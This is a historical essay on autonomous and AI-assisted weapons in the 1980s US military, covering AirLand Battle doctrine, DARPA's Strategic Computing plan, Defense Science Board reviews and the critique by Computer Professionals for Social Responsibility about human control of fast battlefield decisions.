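# Autonomous and AI-assisted weapons in the 1980s US military: speed, lethality and human control of battlefield decisions

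## The fast and crowded battlefield that US planners expected

Autonomous and AI-assisted weapons are weapons and command systems in which a computer does some of the work of finding targets, judging threats or deciding when to fire. The US military had owned simple versions since the Second World War, and in the 1980s the Department of Defense set out to build far more capable ones. Its planners argued that battles were becoming too fast, too destructive and too full of data for people to manage without intelligent machines. Critics, including Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American association of computer scientists founded in 1981, countered that if a decision had to be made within seconds or minutes, nobody would have time to catch the machine's mistakes.

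### Fewer weapons against more

In Cold War Europe, NATO, the American-led alliance, faced the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. American officers expected to fight outnumbered. In the 1976 edition of its main field manual, the US Army told them to assume the enemy would have weapons about as good as their own and more of them, at least at the start. It also warned of sharply rising lethality, meaning how much a weapon or force destroys in a given time, and of very high losses in short periods.

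In the Defense Science Board's *1981 Summer Study Panel on Technology Base* (1981), a panel of scientists, executives and officials credited better US technology with offsetting the larger Soviet forces, but warned that the lead was eroding. The panel wrote that the Soviet Union was producing several times as many engineers a year as the United States, while the Pentagon's research money shrank in real terms. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official in charge of command and communications, told a symposium covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I* (1984) that the Soviets "are outspending us and outproducing us". The panel and Latham were arguing for larger budgets, so their claims about Soviet strength deserve some caution. Their reasoning still holds, because a force with fewer tanks, ships and crews needs each one to find and hit more targets.

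At sea, planners worried about massed missile attacks. Soviet Backfire bombers could launch cruise missiles from long range. Harold Kitson, a Navy official at the same symposium, described carrier fighters spreading out over an area equal to a third of the continental United States to intercept approaching bombers. If enough bombers got through, a ship might face many fast missiles at once. The Navy had faced a cruder form of the problem in 1945, when Japanese pilots crashed their aircraft into ships off Okinawa. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021), a former deputy secretary of defense, traced the automation of American air defence to those raids and then to the fear of atomic bombers. He noted that both the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defence systems had an automatic mode for raids large enough to overwhelm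 their operators.

Precision weapons also put pressure on forces to act quickly. By Work's figures, half the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from the aim point, which is why commanders sent as many as 1,000 bombers against one target. Guided weapons eventually cut the average miss to tens of feet or less. Once a few shots can destroy any target that can be located, the main difficulty is finding the target and deciding to fire before it moves or fires first.

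### AirLand Battle

The Army rewrote its doctrine, its agreed way of fighting, with these conditions in mind. Critics had nicknamed the 1976 version "Active Defense" and complained that it concentrated on the front line. Soviet armies planned to attack in echelons, one wave behind another, so a defender worn out by the first wave would then face a fresh one. *AirLand battle emerges* (2023), a short history from the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, describes how aircraft, attack helicopters and long-range fire would hit the next echelon before it arrived, while ground troops fought the first.

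The US Army set out its new doctrine, AirLand Battle, in *Operations* (1982), also called Field Manual 100-5. Striking deep depended on sensors and communications that could deliver intelligence almost immediately, because a column on the road would move within hours. The other half of the doctrine was speed of decision. American forces had to "make decisions and act more quickly than the enemy", and do so repeatedly, so that each time the enemy began to counter one move, another upset his plan. The manual described command as a cycle of learning what is going on, deciding, giving orders and keeping track of the results. It judged the cycle mainly by whether it ran efficiently and faster than the enemy's.

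That test is relative, so it has no natural stopping point, unlike a fixed goal such as deciding in under an hour. When each side tries to decide faster than the other, every improvement by one gives the other a reason to speed up. A contemporary critic writing for MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, argued that the emphasis on seizing the initiative also favoured offensive strikes and so made war in the region more likely.

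The Army's claims about tempo, the rate at which a battle demands decisions, were narrower than later uses of the word might suggest. The best-known sentence is about nuclear weapons, whose effects would "increase the tempo of decisive combat". Engagements would be "short and violent", and decisive battles might last hours instead of days or weeks. The manual's claim about conventional fighting was more modest: better sensors and the threat of counterstrikes meant that troops who massed for an attack had to finish quickly. The Army was less guarded about lethality. It expected "increasingly sophisticated and lethal weapons used over large areas", and enemy systems whose range and lethality matched or exceeded those of American ones.

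Yet the manual relied mostly on people to handle these conditions. Because "the chaos of battle will not allow absolute control", commanders were to issue mission orders, which state the objective, the necessary limits and the available resources and leave the rest to the subordinate. A lieutenant who saw an opening should take it without asking. If his orders no longer fitted the situation and he could not reach his commander, he should act as he knew the commander would, and report afterwards. So the Army already had one serious way to deal with a shortage of time, which was to let someone closer to the event decide. Anyone who argued that fast battles required machines to make decisions had to show why this would fail.

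### Time, information and danger

The planners' case is hard to judge partly because they often failed to separate three claims: that there was too little time to decide, that there was too much information to absorb, and that the battlefield was too deadly for crews. Any of these could be true without the others, and each supports building a different kind of machine.

A crew may have only seconds between a sensor detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can work. If the crew spends most of that time collecting and comparing reports, a computer that does the comparing gives them longer to think, so the shortage of time is a reason to help people decide. It is a reason to remove human judgement, or to have people make the judgement earlier, only if the judgement itself takes too long.

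The claim about information concerns saturation, which occurs when more targets or data arrive than a crew or system can deal with in the time available. The US Army warned commanders not to gather more detail than they needed and so "clog the flow of timely, vital information". It also predicted that electronic warfare would leave commanders struggling to find out what was happening, and that small units would fight without knowing what the rest of the force was doing. A commander could easily have too much data and still not know enough about the battle. Software that sorts and ranks reports helps with the excess, and can do so without firing a weapon, but it cannot recover a report that jamming has blocked.

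Danger to crews is a reason to take them out of the vehicle, but they can still make the decisions, since an operator some miles away can drive and fire by radio. Danger is a reason for autonomy only if the enemy is also expected to cut the radio link. Advisers on the Defense Science Board panel had this risk in mind when they wrote that designers could make an autonomous weapon "impervious to conventional jamming". Lethality is also a reason to check a weapon's decisions, because the more it destroys in a given time, the more harm one wrong decision does.

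### Eighty seconds and twenty missiles

An example with invented numbers illustrates the claim about time. Twenty missiles are approaching a ship, and the crew has 80 seconds to engage them. The ship has two firing channels, and each takes 10 seconds to engage one missile. Each channel can therefore engage eight missiles in the time available, so the ship can engage 16 of the 20.

Now let the officers deliberate for 20 seconds before the first shot. Sixty seconds remain, each channel completes six engagements, and the ship engages 12. In general:

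engagements = channels × (time available − delay) ÷ time per engagement

with the result of the division rounded down to a whole number. Twenty seconds of thought have doubled the number of missiles that nobody engages, from four to eight. This, in miniature, is the planners' argument, and as arithmetic it is sound.

The number of targets the ship can engage also depends on when the crew deliberates. Suppose nobody deliberates at the outset, but an operator spends two seconds approving each shot while the channel stands idle. Each engagement then takes 12 seconds, and each of the two channels completes six, for a total of 12 again. If the operator instead approves the next target during the current engagement, only the first approvals cause delay, and the ship engages 14. With a third channel, the crew could deliberate for the full 20 seconds and still engage 18 targets, more than the two-channel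 ship manages with no deliberation.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes all 20 contacts are hostile missiles, which is often in doubt. Some may be false targets, such as decoys or radar errors. If six of the 20 are false, a ship that immediately fires at 16 contacts chosen at random will leave an average of 2.8 real missiles unengaged. A ship that first spends 20 seconds identifying the false targets has time for only 12 shots, but it can aim them all at the 14 real missiles, leaving two unengaged. The two approaches do equally well when five targets are false, and studying first is better when there are more. This assumes the study identifies every false target, which is optimistic.

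Other contacts may be friendly aircraft. Kitson told the 1984 symposium that the Air Force and Navy needed compatible systems for telling friend from foe if they were to operate together "without shooting each other down". The formula also leaves out the harm done by firing at the wrong target. Firing at a decoy wastes a missile, but when the Aegis cruiser Vincennes fired at an airliner in 1988, it killed everyone aboard. Because the formula counts the harm from taking time to decide but not the benefit, it cannot show that delay is a mistake.

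### From decision aid to autonomous weapon

A crew and a weapon can share the work in several ways, which range roughly from mostly manual to mostly automatic. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | The machine's part | The person's part | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision aid | Interprets data or proposes an action | Makes the choice and acts on it | Nothing fires |
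| Human approval | Prepares the shot and waits | Says yes or no | Nothing fires |
| Human veto | Prepares the shot and fires | May stop it in time | The weapon fires |
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets | Launches it or switches it on | Once active, the weapon fires |

American forces had experience with much of this ladder by the early 1980s. SAGE, the continental air defence network of the late 1950s, began as a decision aid. In Work's account, it combined radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each target, and the operators gave the order. In their automatic modes, Patriot and Aegis fired unless a human vetoed the engagement. The CAPTOR mine, which the Navy fielded in 1979, was at the far end of the ladder. It was a torpedo in a capsule, anchored in deep water, that listened for hostile submarines and attacked with no further human decision.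 The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the early 1980s, which the Navy never used in combat, flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch.

A missile that homes on a target is not necessarily autonomous in this sense. When a pilot fires a heat-seeking missile at an aircraft, the pilot has chosen the target before activating the weapon. With CAPTOR, a person activates the weapon, which then selects its own target. The Pentagon adopted this distinction as formal policy only in 2012, and writers in the 1980s used the term more loosely. In the 1981 study, "autonomous weapon" covered any cruise missile, torpedo or mine that could take over some of the functions of a crewed system.

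The faster a weapon fires, the more control an officer loses by moving from approving each shot to vetoing it. The ship in the example fires 16 times in 80 seconds, or once every five seconds on average. An officer who needs 10 seconds to assess a target can examine only half of those shots. The other half are fired without review, so in effect they were decided earlier, when someone switched the system on.

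That earlier decision is a case of advance delegation, in which people set the conditions for action beforehand and take no part when it happens. Advance delegation describes when people decide rather than how much the machine does, so it is not another rung on the ladder. The crew that lays a CAPTOR minefield delegates in advance, but so does a general who issues a mission order. Rules of engagement, the standing orders on when, against whom and with what force troops may fire, also set conditions ahead of time, though a person usually applies them. A human subordinate can notice that the conditions no longer serve their purpose, whereas a machine of the 1980s applied them as written.

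Much therefore depended on whether people could specify the conditions completely, and for CAPTOR they very nearly could. Work judged the risk of an unintended attack extremely low, because the deep sea held no civilian objects, the mine did not target surface ships, and friendly submarines knew which areas to avoid. The conditions would be harder to specify for a road where refugees were mixed with retreating tanks.

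### Expert systems and the 1981 study

For less orderly settings, planners put their hopes in artificial intelligence, above all in expert systems, which are programs that reason with if-then rules taken from human specialists. An air defence rule might be "if a contact is closing fast and does not answer the identification signal, then raise its threat rating." The program compares the facts it holds with the "if" part of each rule, adds the conclusions of matching rules to those facts, and repeats this until it reaches an answer. The rules are stored in a "knowledge base", separate from the logic that applies them, so in principle a specialist can add one without rewriting the program. Relying on such rules is also a weakness, because an enemy has every incentive to supply inputs they don't cover. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, observed that the early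 systems could handle only tightly defined inputs and were hard to update and maintain.

The 1981 Defense Science Board study helped put AI on the Pentagon's agenda. The panel, chaired by George Heilmeier of Texas Instruments, chose 17 technologies that it thought could improve some military capability roughly tenfold. Members scored each one on opportunity and risk, then divided the opportunity total by the risk total to get a "figure of merit". They considered machine intelligence, their name for AI, very promising but risky. It ranked third for opportunity, behind advanced software and stealth, but seventh on the figure of merit, and it was not among the ten least risky technologies. (Salisbury puts AI second on the list, which does not match the panel's own table.)

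The panel's background paper on the subject predicted autonomous weapons, computers that a commander could question in ordinary English, and a "revolutionary" improvement in decisions made under high stress. It also described a science at a very early stage, with about 250 qualified people in the country and perhaps 25 able to lead a project. The Pentagon was spending about $13.2 million a year on contracts in the field, mostly for basic research with little emphasis on military uses. The panel wanted more money and more attention to applications, and proposed a target of at least one significant new defence application each year after 1985.

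DARPA, the Pentagon's sponsor of long-range research, took up the cause on a much larger scale in *Strategic Computing* (1983). A Defense Science Board task force under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg reviewed the prospects in *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984). The report supported the effort, but one of its tables showed how far expert systems were from meeting military needs. A typical laboratory demonstration used 100 rules and could take a day to respond, while a life-or-death application would need 10,000 rules and an answer in one second.

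Faster computers might close the gap in speed, but someone would still have to extract each rule from human experts, and the task force thought this might cost more than all the other hardware and software combined. Its members could not agree on how soon any of the applications would arrive, and some feared that premature expectations would distort the next decade's weapons purchases. The task force published its members' conflicting views in separate signed appendices.

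## DARPA's 1983 Strategic Computing plan

DARPA issued *Strategic Computing* on 28 October 1983. The agency proposed to create a new generation of "machine intelligence" and demonstrate it in three military projects: a self-driving vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders direct an aircraft carrier group in battle. Most of the document is about chips, software and schedules. Its case that the armed forces needed this technology takes up three pages.

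### The argument

DARPA's case runs roughly as follows:

1. Weapons have become faster and reach further, so battles unfold more quickly.
2. The people fighting them receive more information than they can absorb, and have very little time to make complex decisions.
3. Computers could help, but battles have also become less predictable, and existing computers cope badly with anything their designers did not foresee.
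4. The armed forces therefore need computers that can adapt, which requires machine intelligence.

DARPA gave no figures for the claim about speed. It treated the claim as common knowledge and cited the spread of computers through the armed forces as one result.

The plan described in detail how military personnel became saturated with information. Crews of aircraft, tanks and ships worked amid noise, vibration and violent manoeuvres, while each new sensor, weapon and threat added to what they had to take in. Even if a computer had the right answer, DARPA doubted that an operator could receive, interpret and act on it in time, because machines communicated so inefficiently with people. Headquarters had a similar problem. Greater uncertainty forced planners to consider more options, enemy deception made good information harder to get, and staffs grew as a result. These problems are reasons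 to build better decision aids, but not machines that act alone.

DARPA's argument depends mostly on its claim about unpredictability. Without that claim, the Pentagon could have bought more of the computers it already had. DARPA conceded that when something unexpected happened, leaders would often have to "rely solely on their people". By the agency's own account, people were adaptable as well as slow, and it wanted a machine with a computer's speed and a person's flexibility.

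This is a good argument for having that machine if someone can build it, but it is not evidence that anyone can. The same premises also support cheaper responses, such as clearer displays, larger crews, or the Army's practice of letting subordinates act without asking. DARPA's evidence that the machine was possible came mainly from expert systems, where it saw "perhaps the most stunning advances" in computing. It wrote that some of these programs already analysed situations as well as capable humans did.

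### The radar that lost four aircraft

DARPA illustrated the problem with a story from an unnamed "recent conflict". One side had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to find aircraft and follow them automatically through any manoeuvre, without being fooled by decoys. The other side owned the same radar, and its pilots began to approach in groups of four and split off suddenly in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the centre of the group until it had lost all four.

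If four aircraft spread out evenly until each is a kilometre from the centre of the group, their average position is still the centre, so a radar that follows the average points at empty sky.

According to DARPA, the solution was logically simple, but the troops had no way to put it into the machine. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and have it flown to the radar sites. Even as a crash programme, this took several days.

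The story shows that a simple trick can completely defeat a fixed program, and that an enemy who owns a copy of the machine is well placed to find the trick. Several days is a long time to go without a working radar. But people in the field noticed and diagnosed the failure, and others worked out the answer. The delay came from programming, checking and delivering the fix. The obvious remedy is software that troops can change on the spot. Much of DARPA's promise for expert systems was that a user could alter the knowledge base quickly and the program could explain its reasoning, which would make situations like the "radar problem" easier to handle. That would be a real improvement, though a much more modest one than machine intelligence.

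It also leaves two difficulties. The first is that somebody has to see the trick before writing a rule against it, so an expert system without such a rule would also have lost the four aircraft the first time. To follow them on that first occasion, it would have to recognise a situation that nobody had described to it, which is a much harder problem. The second is testing, which accounted for some of those several days. If an operator adds a rule overnight that makes the radar treat any spreading group as separate aircraft, the radar may start tracking decoys that its designers had programmed it to ignore, and nobody will know until the next raid.

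The example is a much stronger argument for software that people can repair quickly than for machines that work without people. The radar was already automatic, and people were able to fix it because someone was watching it and the war lasted long enough.

### What DARPA wrote about control

DARPA discussed human control in a few sentences of the plan's military chapter. It reported that commanders were "particularly concerned" about the role of autonomous systems in the transition from peace to war, "when rules of engagement may be altered quickly".

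An unidentified aircraft flying towards a ship may be a nuisance in the morning and a legitimate target in the afternoon, after an attack elsewhere. If diplomats then arrange a ceasefire, the rules change back. A crew can receive the new order by radio and understand its purpose. If an autonomous vehicle is already on its mission, someone has to be able to contact it, and the new order has to change how its program behaves in the way the officer intended. The chapter contains no proposal for how to do this, and no discussion of whether a person would approve each attack or be able to veto it.

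DARPA instead turned to an extreme case, defence against nuclear missiles. Such a system would have to react so fast that the country would probably have to place "almost complete reliance" on automation. DARPA also expected the factors affecting the system's decisions to be very complex and unpredictable. These were the conditions in which the radar had failed, except that a missile attack would leave no time to send new software. DARPA took this as a reason to develop better computers, though it could equally be a reason to doubt whether anyone should build the defence.

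DARPA was more enthusiastic in its introduction, writing that the United States might launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on long and complex reconnaissance and attack missions, instead of simple guided missiles or remotely piloted vehicles. The contrast with remote piloting suggests that DARPA meant vehicles with nobody at the controls, though it did not specify whether a person would choose the targets before launch. DARPA expected machines to leave people freer to set objectives and to judge "the compelling aspects of the moment". People can set objectives in advance for a vehicle that is out of contact, but they can judge the moment only if it reports back and waits for an answer, which gives up some of the speed it was built to provide.

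DARPA also claimed that the new systems would "raise the threshold and diminish the likelihood of major conflict". It seems to have reasoned that an enemy who expects his massed forces to fail is less likely to attack. This ordinary deterrence argument may well be right for weapons that are useful only in defence. But a vehicle that can travel far and attack on its own is also useful to an attacker, and DARPA did not consider what would happen once both sides had such vehicles.

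### Cooper, Kahn and the three applications

The plan began as a proposal to fund computer science, and the argument for its use on the battlefield came later. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman (2002) traced the plan's origins in *Strategic Computing: DARPA and the Quest for Machine Intelligence, 1983–1993*. DARPA commissioned this history but stopped funding it before it was finished.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wrote the first version of the plan in September 1982. He believed microchips, computer design and artificial intelligence were ready for rapid progress after years of tight budgets. He wanted between $648 million and $730 million over six years, and he expected only one or two specific military applications to get properly under way in that time. His main justification was competition with Japan, whose government had launched a large "Fifth Generation" computing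 programme.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, liked the idea but doubted he could sell it in that form. He had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where managers set a goal and worked back from it to a schedule. He also thought DARPA's computing money produced too many university papers and too few products. When he privately tried out the proposal on members of Congress and their aides, they were friendly but told him that a request this large needed a clear and forceful case. Generals and admirals were unlikely to get excited about computer architecture, but they might support something that helped a pilot hit a target.

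Kahn objected that nobody can schedule a discovery. He compared Cooper's demand to asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. He expected better technology to lead to military uses, but he could not say which ones or when. If DARPA promised a particular machine by a particular year, researchers might also spend their time forcing it to work and neglect more promising directions.

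Kahn compromised in a second draft in May 1983, which included a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an autonomous underwater vehicle. It presented the Soviet Union, rather than Japan, as the threat. Cooper was still not satisfied. While Kahn was in hospital for surgery, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly recruited to DARPA, rewrite the plan with a small team. A land vehicle replaced the underwater one, so that the Army, Navy and Air Force had one project each. Kahn found the result "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the timetables Cooper wanted on condition that nobody's name appeared on the document.

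Conway's version also reversed the order of reasoning. Kahn had pictured better chips leading to better computers, then to better AI, and eventually to military uses. In the published plan, the three applications set the requirements for the AI, which set them for the computers, which set them for the chips. Roland and Shiman thought the two approaches incompatible. They also thought the plan left a practical problem unsolved, because the application managers had to start designing around technology that did not exist. If the managers waited for it, they would miss their deadlines, and if they used what they could already buy, the applications would no longer drive the research.

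Cooper had visited Japan and come home believing that its researchers were behind and on the wrong track, but he later admitted that he had still used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private conversations with legislators. This worked so well that a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

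This history doesn't refute the argument about fast battles, which could be sound whatever DARPA's motives were. But it does suggest that the argument was not what led DARPA to the programme, since the justification moved from Japan to the Soviet Union to the battlefield while the research at the core stayed much the same. DARPA's budget points the same way:

| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
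|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base (AI, computers, chips) | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Infrastructure (networks, research machines, chip-making services) | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

DARPA estimated that the plan would cost about $600 million over the first five years, but it broke down the spending for only the first three. The applications that dominated its sales pitch were to receive $48 million of the $295 million planned for those three years, or about 16 per cent.

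### The Defense Science Board's seven applications

Cooper also wanted outside support. The Defense Science Board task force under Joshua Lederberg, which reported in December 1984, had limited independence from DARPA. Cooper was its official sponsor, his agency paid for it, and one of his programme managers was its executive secretary. According to the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Supercomputer Applications Meeting Minutes* (1983), Lederberg reminded members that DARPA had requested the study and that they should take its programme into account, though their recommendations should stand on their own merit.

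At that meeting, in August 1983, the members had four candidates: autonomous vehicles, electronic warfare, an automated pilot's assistant and missile defence. For missile defence, they had the existing Aegis and Patriot systems in mind. The final report listed seven candidates, and by then missile defence meant stopping a Soviet nuclear attack, partly from space.

The members' reasons varied by application. For three applications, the main problem was too much information. In electronic warfare, which includes finding and jamming enemy radio and radar, Robert Everett and James Croke reported an estimate that 5,000 signals a second might switch on or off in a single frequency band. A planning staff could not sort these and assign jammers to them by hand. The case for a pilot's associate was similar. The Navy reported that growing volumes of data were saturating the operators on its larger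 aircraft, while the Army wanted a new helicopter that one or two people could fly and fight. Battle management was to help commanders and their staffs keep track of a changing situation and decide how to respond.

Lack of time was the deciding reason for autonomy only in missile defence. William Perry and Duane Adams wrote that such a system would have to respond within seconds, would get no second chance and, "once enabled", must be able to work without human intervention. The reasons for autonomous vehicles were danger and cost, as they would spare soldiers and keep expensive aircraft and submarines away from enemy fire. The members disagreed about how useful such vehicles would be in combat.

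Warfare simulation would let commanders practise and logistics management would help with supply, so these last two applications had little to do with fast battles. The members who studied aircraft thought the most achievable early use of AI was in maintenance, where it could reduce paperwork.

The Defense Science Board task force called DARPA "absolutely right" to organise its research around three specific problems, but warned that DARPA was developing technology and would not produce smart weapons or even working prototypes of usable military systems. Nobody knew exactly how to make a computer see well enough to drive across country, converse freely with a pilot, or make sense of a changing battle, as the three applications required. The task force described computers as "decision-aids, not weapons", which is hard to reconcile with a list that included missile defence without human intervention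 and vehicles that would find and attack targets on their own. Different members wrote the appendices, which partly explains the discrepancy.

John Cushman, a retired Army general, identified a deeper problem with expert systems for battle management. Nobody had fought a modern war of combined air and land forces on the scale he was considering, so there were, he wrote, no real experts to supply the rules. He proposed using realistic simulations to produce experts, then turning what they had learned into rules. This might work for much of a commander's job, but it would not help against a trick that the simulation's designers had failed to imagine, which was the kind of surprise that had worried DARPA.

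Cushman was sceptical about the Pentagon's record too. The task force had found a 1961 Army film that described a computerised command post, mounted in vans, for field commanders. More than twenty years later, he noted, field commanders had few if any of the aids in the film. He thought the department should learn to use ordinary computers in command posts before it tried intelligent ones.

Two members, Everett and Frederick Brooks, went further. Everett was president of the MITRE Corporation and had helped to develop the SAGE air defence system. Brooks had led the writing of the software for IBM's System/360 computers. Roland and Shiman recount that both doubted AI was as ready as DARPA believed. Brooks complained that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative", and feared that bright young scientists would waste years on problems that were not yet ready to be solved. Everett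 thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of the problems they wanted to solve more than they needed computing power. Their doubts deserve particular weight because both men had built very large systems and seen them work. But Congress had already funded the programme by the time the task force published these doubts.

### A billion dollars by 1993

DARPA never got the steady growth in funding it had planned for Strategic Computing. It spent $68.2 million on the programme in 1985 instead of $95 million, mainly because it transferred some of the work to the new missile defence organisation. Deficit-cutting laws then reduced the money available for 1986 to about $104 million, instead of the planned $150 million. Reagan exempted missile defence from the cuts, so other defence research had to absorb more of them. Funding peaked at $132 million in 1988. Some application projects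 never received the advanced computers they had been counting on.

Kahn and Conway fought over who was in charge, and by November 1984 Cooper had set up a separate applications office and moved Conway into it. In Roland and Shiman's view, this put a new barrier between the people working on applications and the research that was supposed to serve them. Kahn, Conway and Cooper had all left by the end of 1985. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing research in 1987, did not believe that anyone could orchestrate progress across a whole field, and he was unwilling to put more money into expert systems that showed little promise.

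DARPA had spent $1,000,417,775.68 on the programme by the time it ended on 30 June 1993, according to records Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Roland and Shiman concluded that it never achieved the machine intelligence it promised. The Navy got useful planning software, but DARPA cancelled the self-driving land vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Programs that recognised speech or understood written English met or exceeded their goals. The programme also helped turn massively parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors, into practical machines. From the late 1980s DARPA increasingly focused on these computers and the scientific calculations they were good at, and stopped talking about the original aim.

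DART, software for planning military transport that was added late in Strategic Computing, reportedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme. Because logistics planners have hours or days to check what the computer suggests, this is weak evidence about decisions that must be made in seconds.

Roland and Shiman thought Kahn had been the more realistic of the two men, because the applications had depended on what the research made possible and had failed to drive it forward. They counted expert systems, DARPA's answer to the radar that lost four aircraft, among the greatest disappointments. The separate techniques worked, and some planning programs made good use of them, but nobody managed to combine them into the general-purpose reasoning system DARPA had wanted.

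## CPSR's assessment of the plan and the replies to it

Brooks and Everett doubted that AI was ready for the work DARPA had planned for it. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility raised a broader objection that would have applied even if the research had gone well. Three of its members argued that in some military situations no human or machine might be able to decide reliably, and that DARPA was encouraging the government to believe otherwise.

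### A mailing list at Xerox PARC

CPSR grew out of an electronic discussion group that Severo Ornstein and several colleagues started in October 1981 at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a computer laboratory in California. Ornstein had worked on the SAGE air defence network early in his career. Researchers and graduate students from Stanford University soon joined the group. The members wanted to know what computer specialists in particular could do for nuclear disarmament. Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007*, a guide to the group's papers, dates CPSR to 1982, when the members chose the name. CPSR incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before President Reagan announced his missile defence programme.

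Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, drew on archives and interviews with seven leading CPSR figures. They describe how the founders copied Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members opposed nuclear war as doctors and organised in local chapters. Under its own guidelines as a non-profit, CPSR could educate the public but not lobby for particular laws. It reached about 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters at the end of the 1980s. As the Cold War ended, membership fell and CPSR turned towards privacy and civil liberties online.

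Military money dominated American computer science at the time, and PARC was known as a place where people could work without it. CPSR members elsewhere had more to lose. Some missed out on opportunities because the military controlled so much research funding, and a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth. Finn and DuPont think members' willingness to give up lucrative work earned the group credibility. That willingness is a reason to think the members were sincere, but it has little bearing on whether they were right.

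CPSR's members disagreed about whether to argue that military uses of computers were wrong or only that they would not work. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC and co-director of the Palo Alto chapter, often led discussions of this question. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and CPSR's first president, strongly preferred the technical argument, especially about the limits of what computers can do. CPSR mostly took Smith's approach in its public statements. It warned, for example, that a computer failure or a human error could start a nuclear war.

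Technical and moral objections each have a weakness. People with very different politics can accept a technical argument, and computer scientists have the authority to make it. But a sponsor can agree that present computers are inadequate and ask for money to build better ones, which is roughly what DARPA did with its story about the radar. Improved technology may also remove a technical objection while leaving a moral one in place, but programmers have no more authority than anyone else on moral questions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called DARPA's planned robot vehicle "a sort of traveling free fire zone", a largely moral objection that better steering would not have answered.

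### Three trends and one danger

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published a critique of Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. A second article, *The "Strategic Computing Plan": An Assessment*, appeared in February 1985 in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading journal for computing professionals, and the magazine *Computers and People* reprinted it that spring. The three objected to relying on automated decisions in critical military situations. They said they had no quarrel with the research on chips and software, with military projects as such, or with AI as a technology.

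CPSR's assessment began with three trends in modern warfare. Weapons were becoming more powerful, so any action, intended or not, could do more harm. Planning and execution were moving further apart in time and distance, which made the armed forces depend on large, indirect systems of command and communication. The pace of warfare was also rising, so a miscalculation could have enormous effects before anyone could control them.

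The trends are worse in combination than separately. If a staff plans a strike months ahead and a crew on another continent carries it out, the crew may not know which of the staff's assumptions have since become false. They can ask if they have a day, but probably not if they have only ten minutes, and if the weapon is large enough, nobody can make up for a mistake afterwards.

DARPA and its critics agreed that battles were speeding up, though neither side gave figures to show it. DARPA thought that shorter decision times made intelligent machines more necessary, while Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought that shorter times made any error, by a machine or a person, harder to correct.

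CPSR's example was the nuclear confrontation, in which two countries could destroy each other in less than an hour. All three trends are most extreme there, so the argument is strongest there and much weaker for the three projects that DARPA planned to build. If a scouting vehicle misreads the ground, the Army may lose the vehicle. Officers planning the movements of a carrier group often have hours to notice a bad suggestion. A fighter pilot has seconds, and his mistakes can kill people but are unlikely to destroy a country.

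CPSR bridged this gap with DARPA's short passage on missile defence, which it took as proof that DARPA meant automatic systems to control strategic weapons as well. That is a fair reading of DARPA's expectations for missile defence, but the passage reveals little about the rest of the programme. The size of the danger differs so much between applications that each needs its own assessment.

### Directions to a friend's house

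The critique's main technical argument is about common sense. DARPA's plan listed common sense among the things that expert systems could now codify, and said that the methods for doing so "have solidified and are now finding wide application". Its example was a person finding their way through a city with a map and some landmarks. If someone described the person's thought processes precisely enough, a programmer could turn them into rules for "local navigation".

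Ornstein, Smith and Suchman happened to use almost the same example but drew the opposite lesson. When you tell a friend how to drive to your house, you don't mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because you assume your friend will cope. Almost anything a person has ever learned may turn out to be relevant on the way, nobody can tell beforehand which parts, and people usually don't notice they are using this knowledge. They concluded that this undermines any attempt to write common sense down.

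A programmer writing driving rules might begin with "if a tree blocks the road, turn back". But the driver can pass on the verge if there is room, unless the verge is deep mud, and the mud doesn't matter if it has frozen. Each exception is easy to add once somebody has thought of it, but the exceptions have exceptions, and the program cannot check whether its list is complete.

AI researchers knew about this difficulty and had tried to get round it. *Mind Games* (Athanasiou, 2010), a mid-1980s essay later republished on a website, described programs built on "scripts", standard sequences of events for familiar situations. In a restaurant script, the customer sits down, orders, eats and pays. The script lets a program make sense of a story about a meal, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to go to a restaurant or for recognising one from the street. Researchers at Berkeley were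 trying to go further by giving programs goals and having them make plans.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Athanasiou quotes, thought that this would also fail, because people acquire common sense by having bodies and growing up in a culture. CPSR's argument did not depend on Dreyfus being right, because nobody had managed to write the rules and no one could tell which were missing.

CPSR argued that a system without common sense is liable to react wrongly to events its designers did not foresee. War is full of such events, as DARPA had emphasised, so CPSR concluded that the system was likely to fail in the circumstances for which DARPA wanted it.

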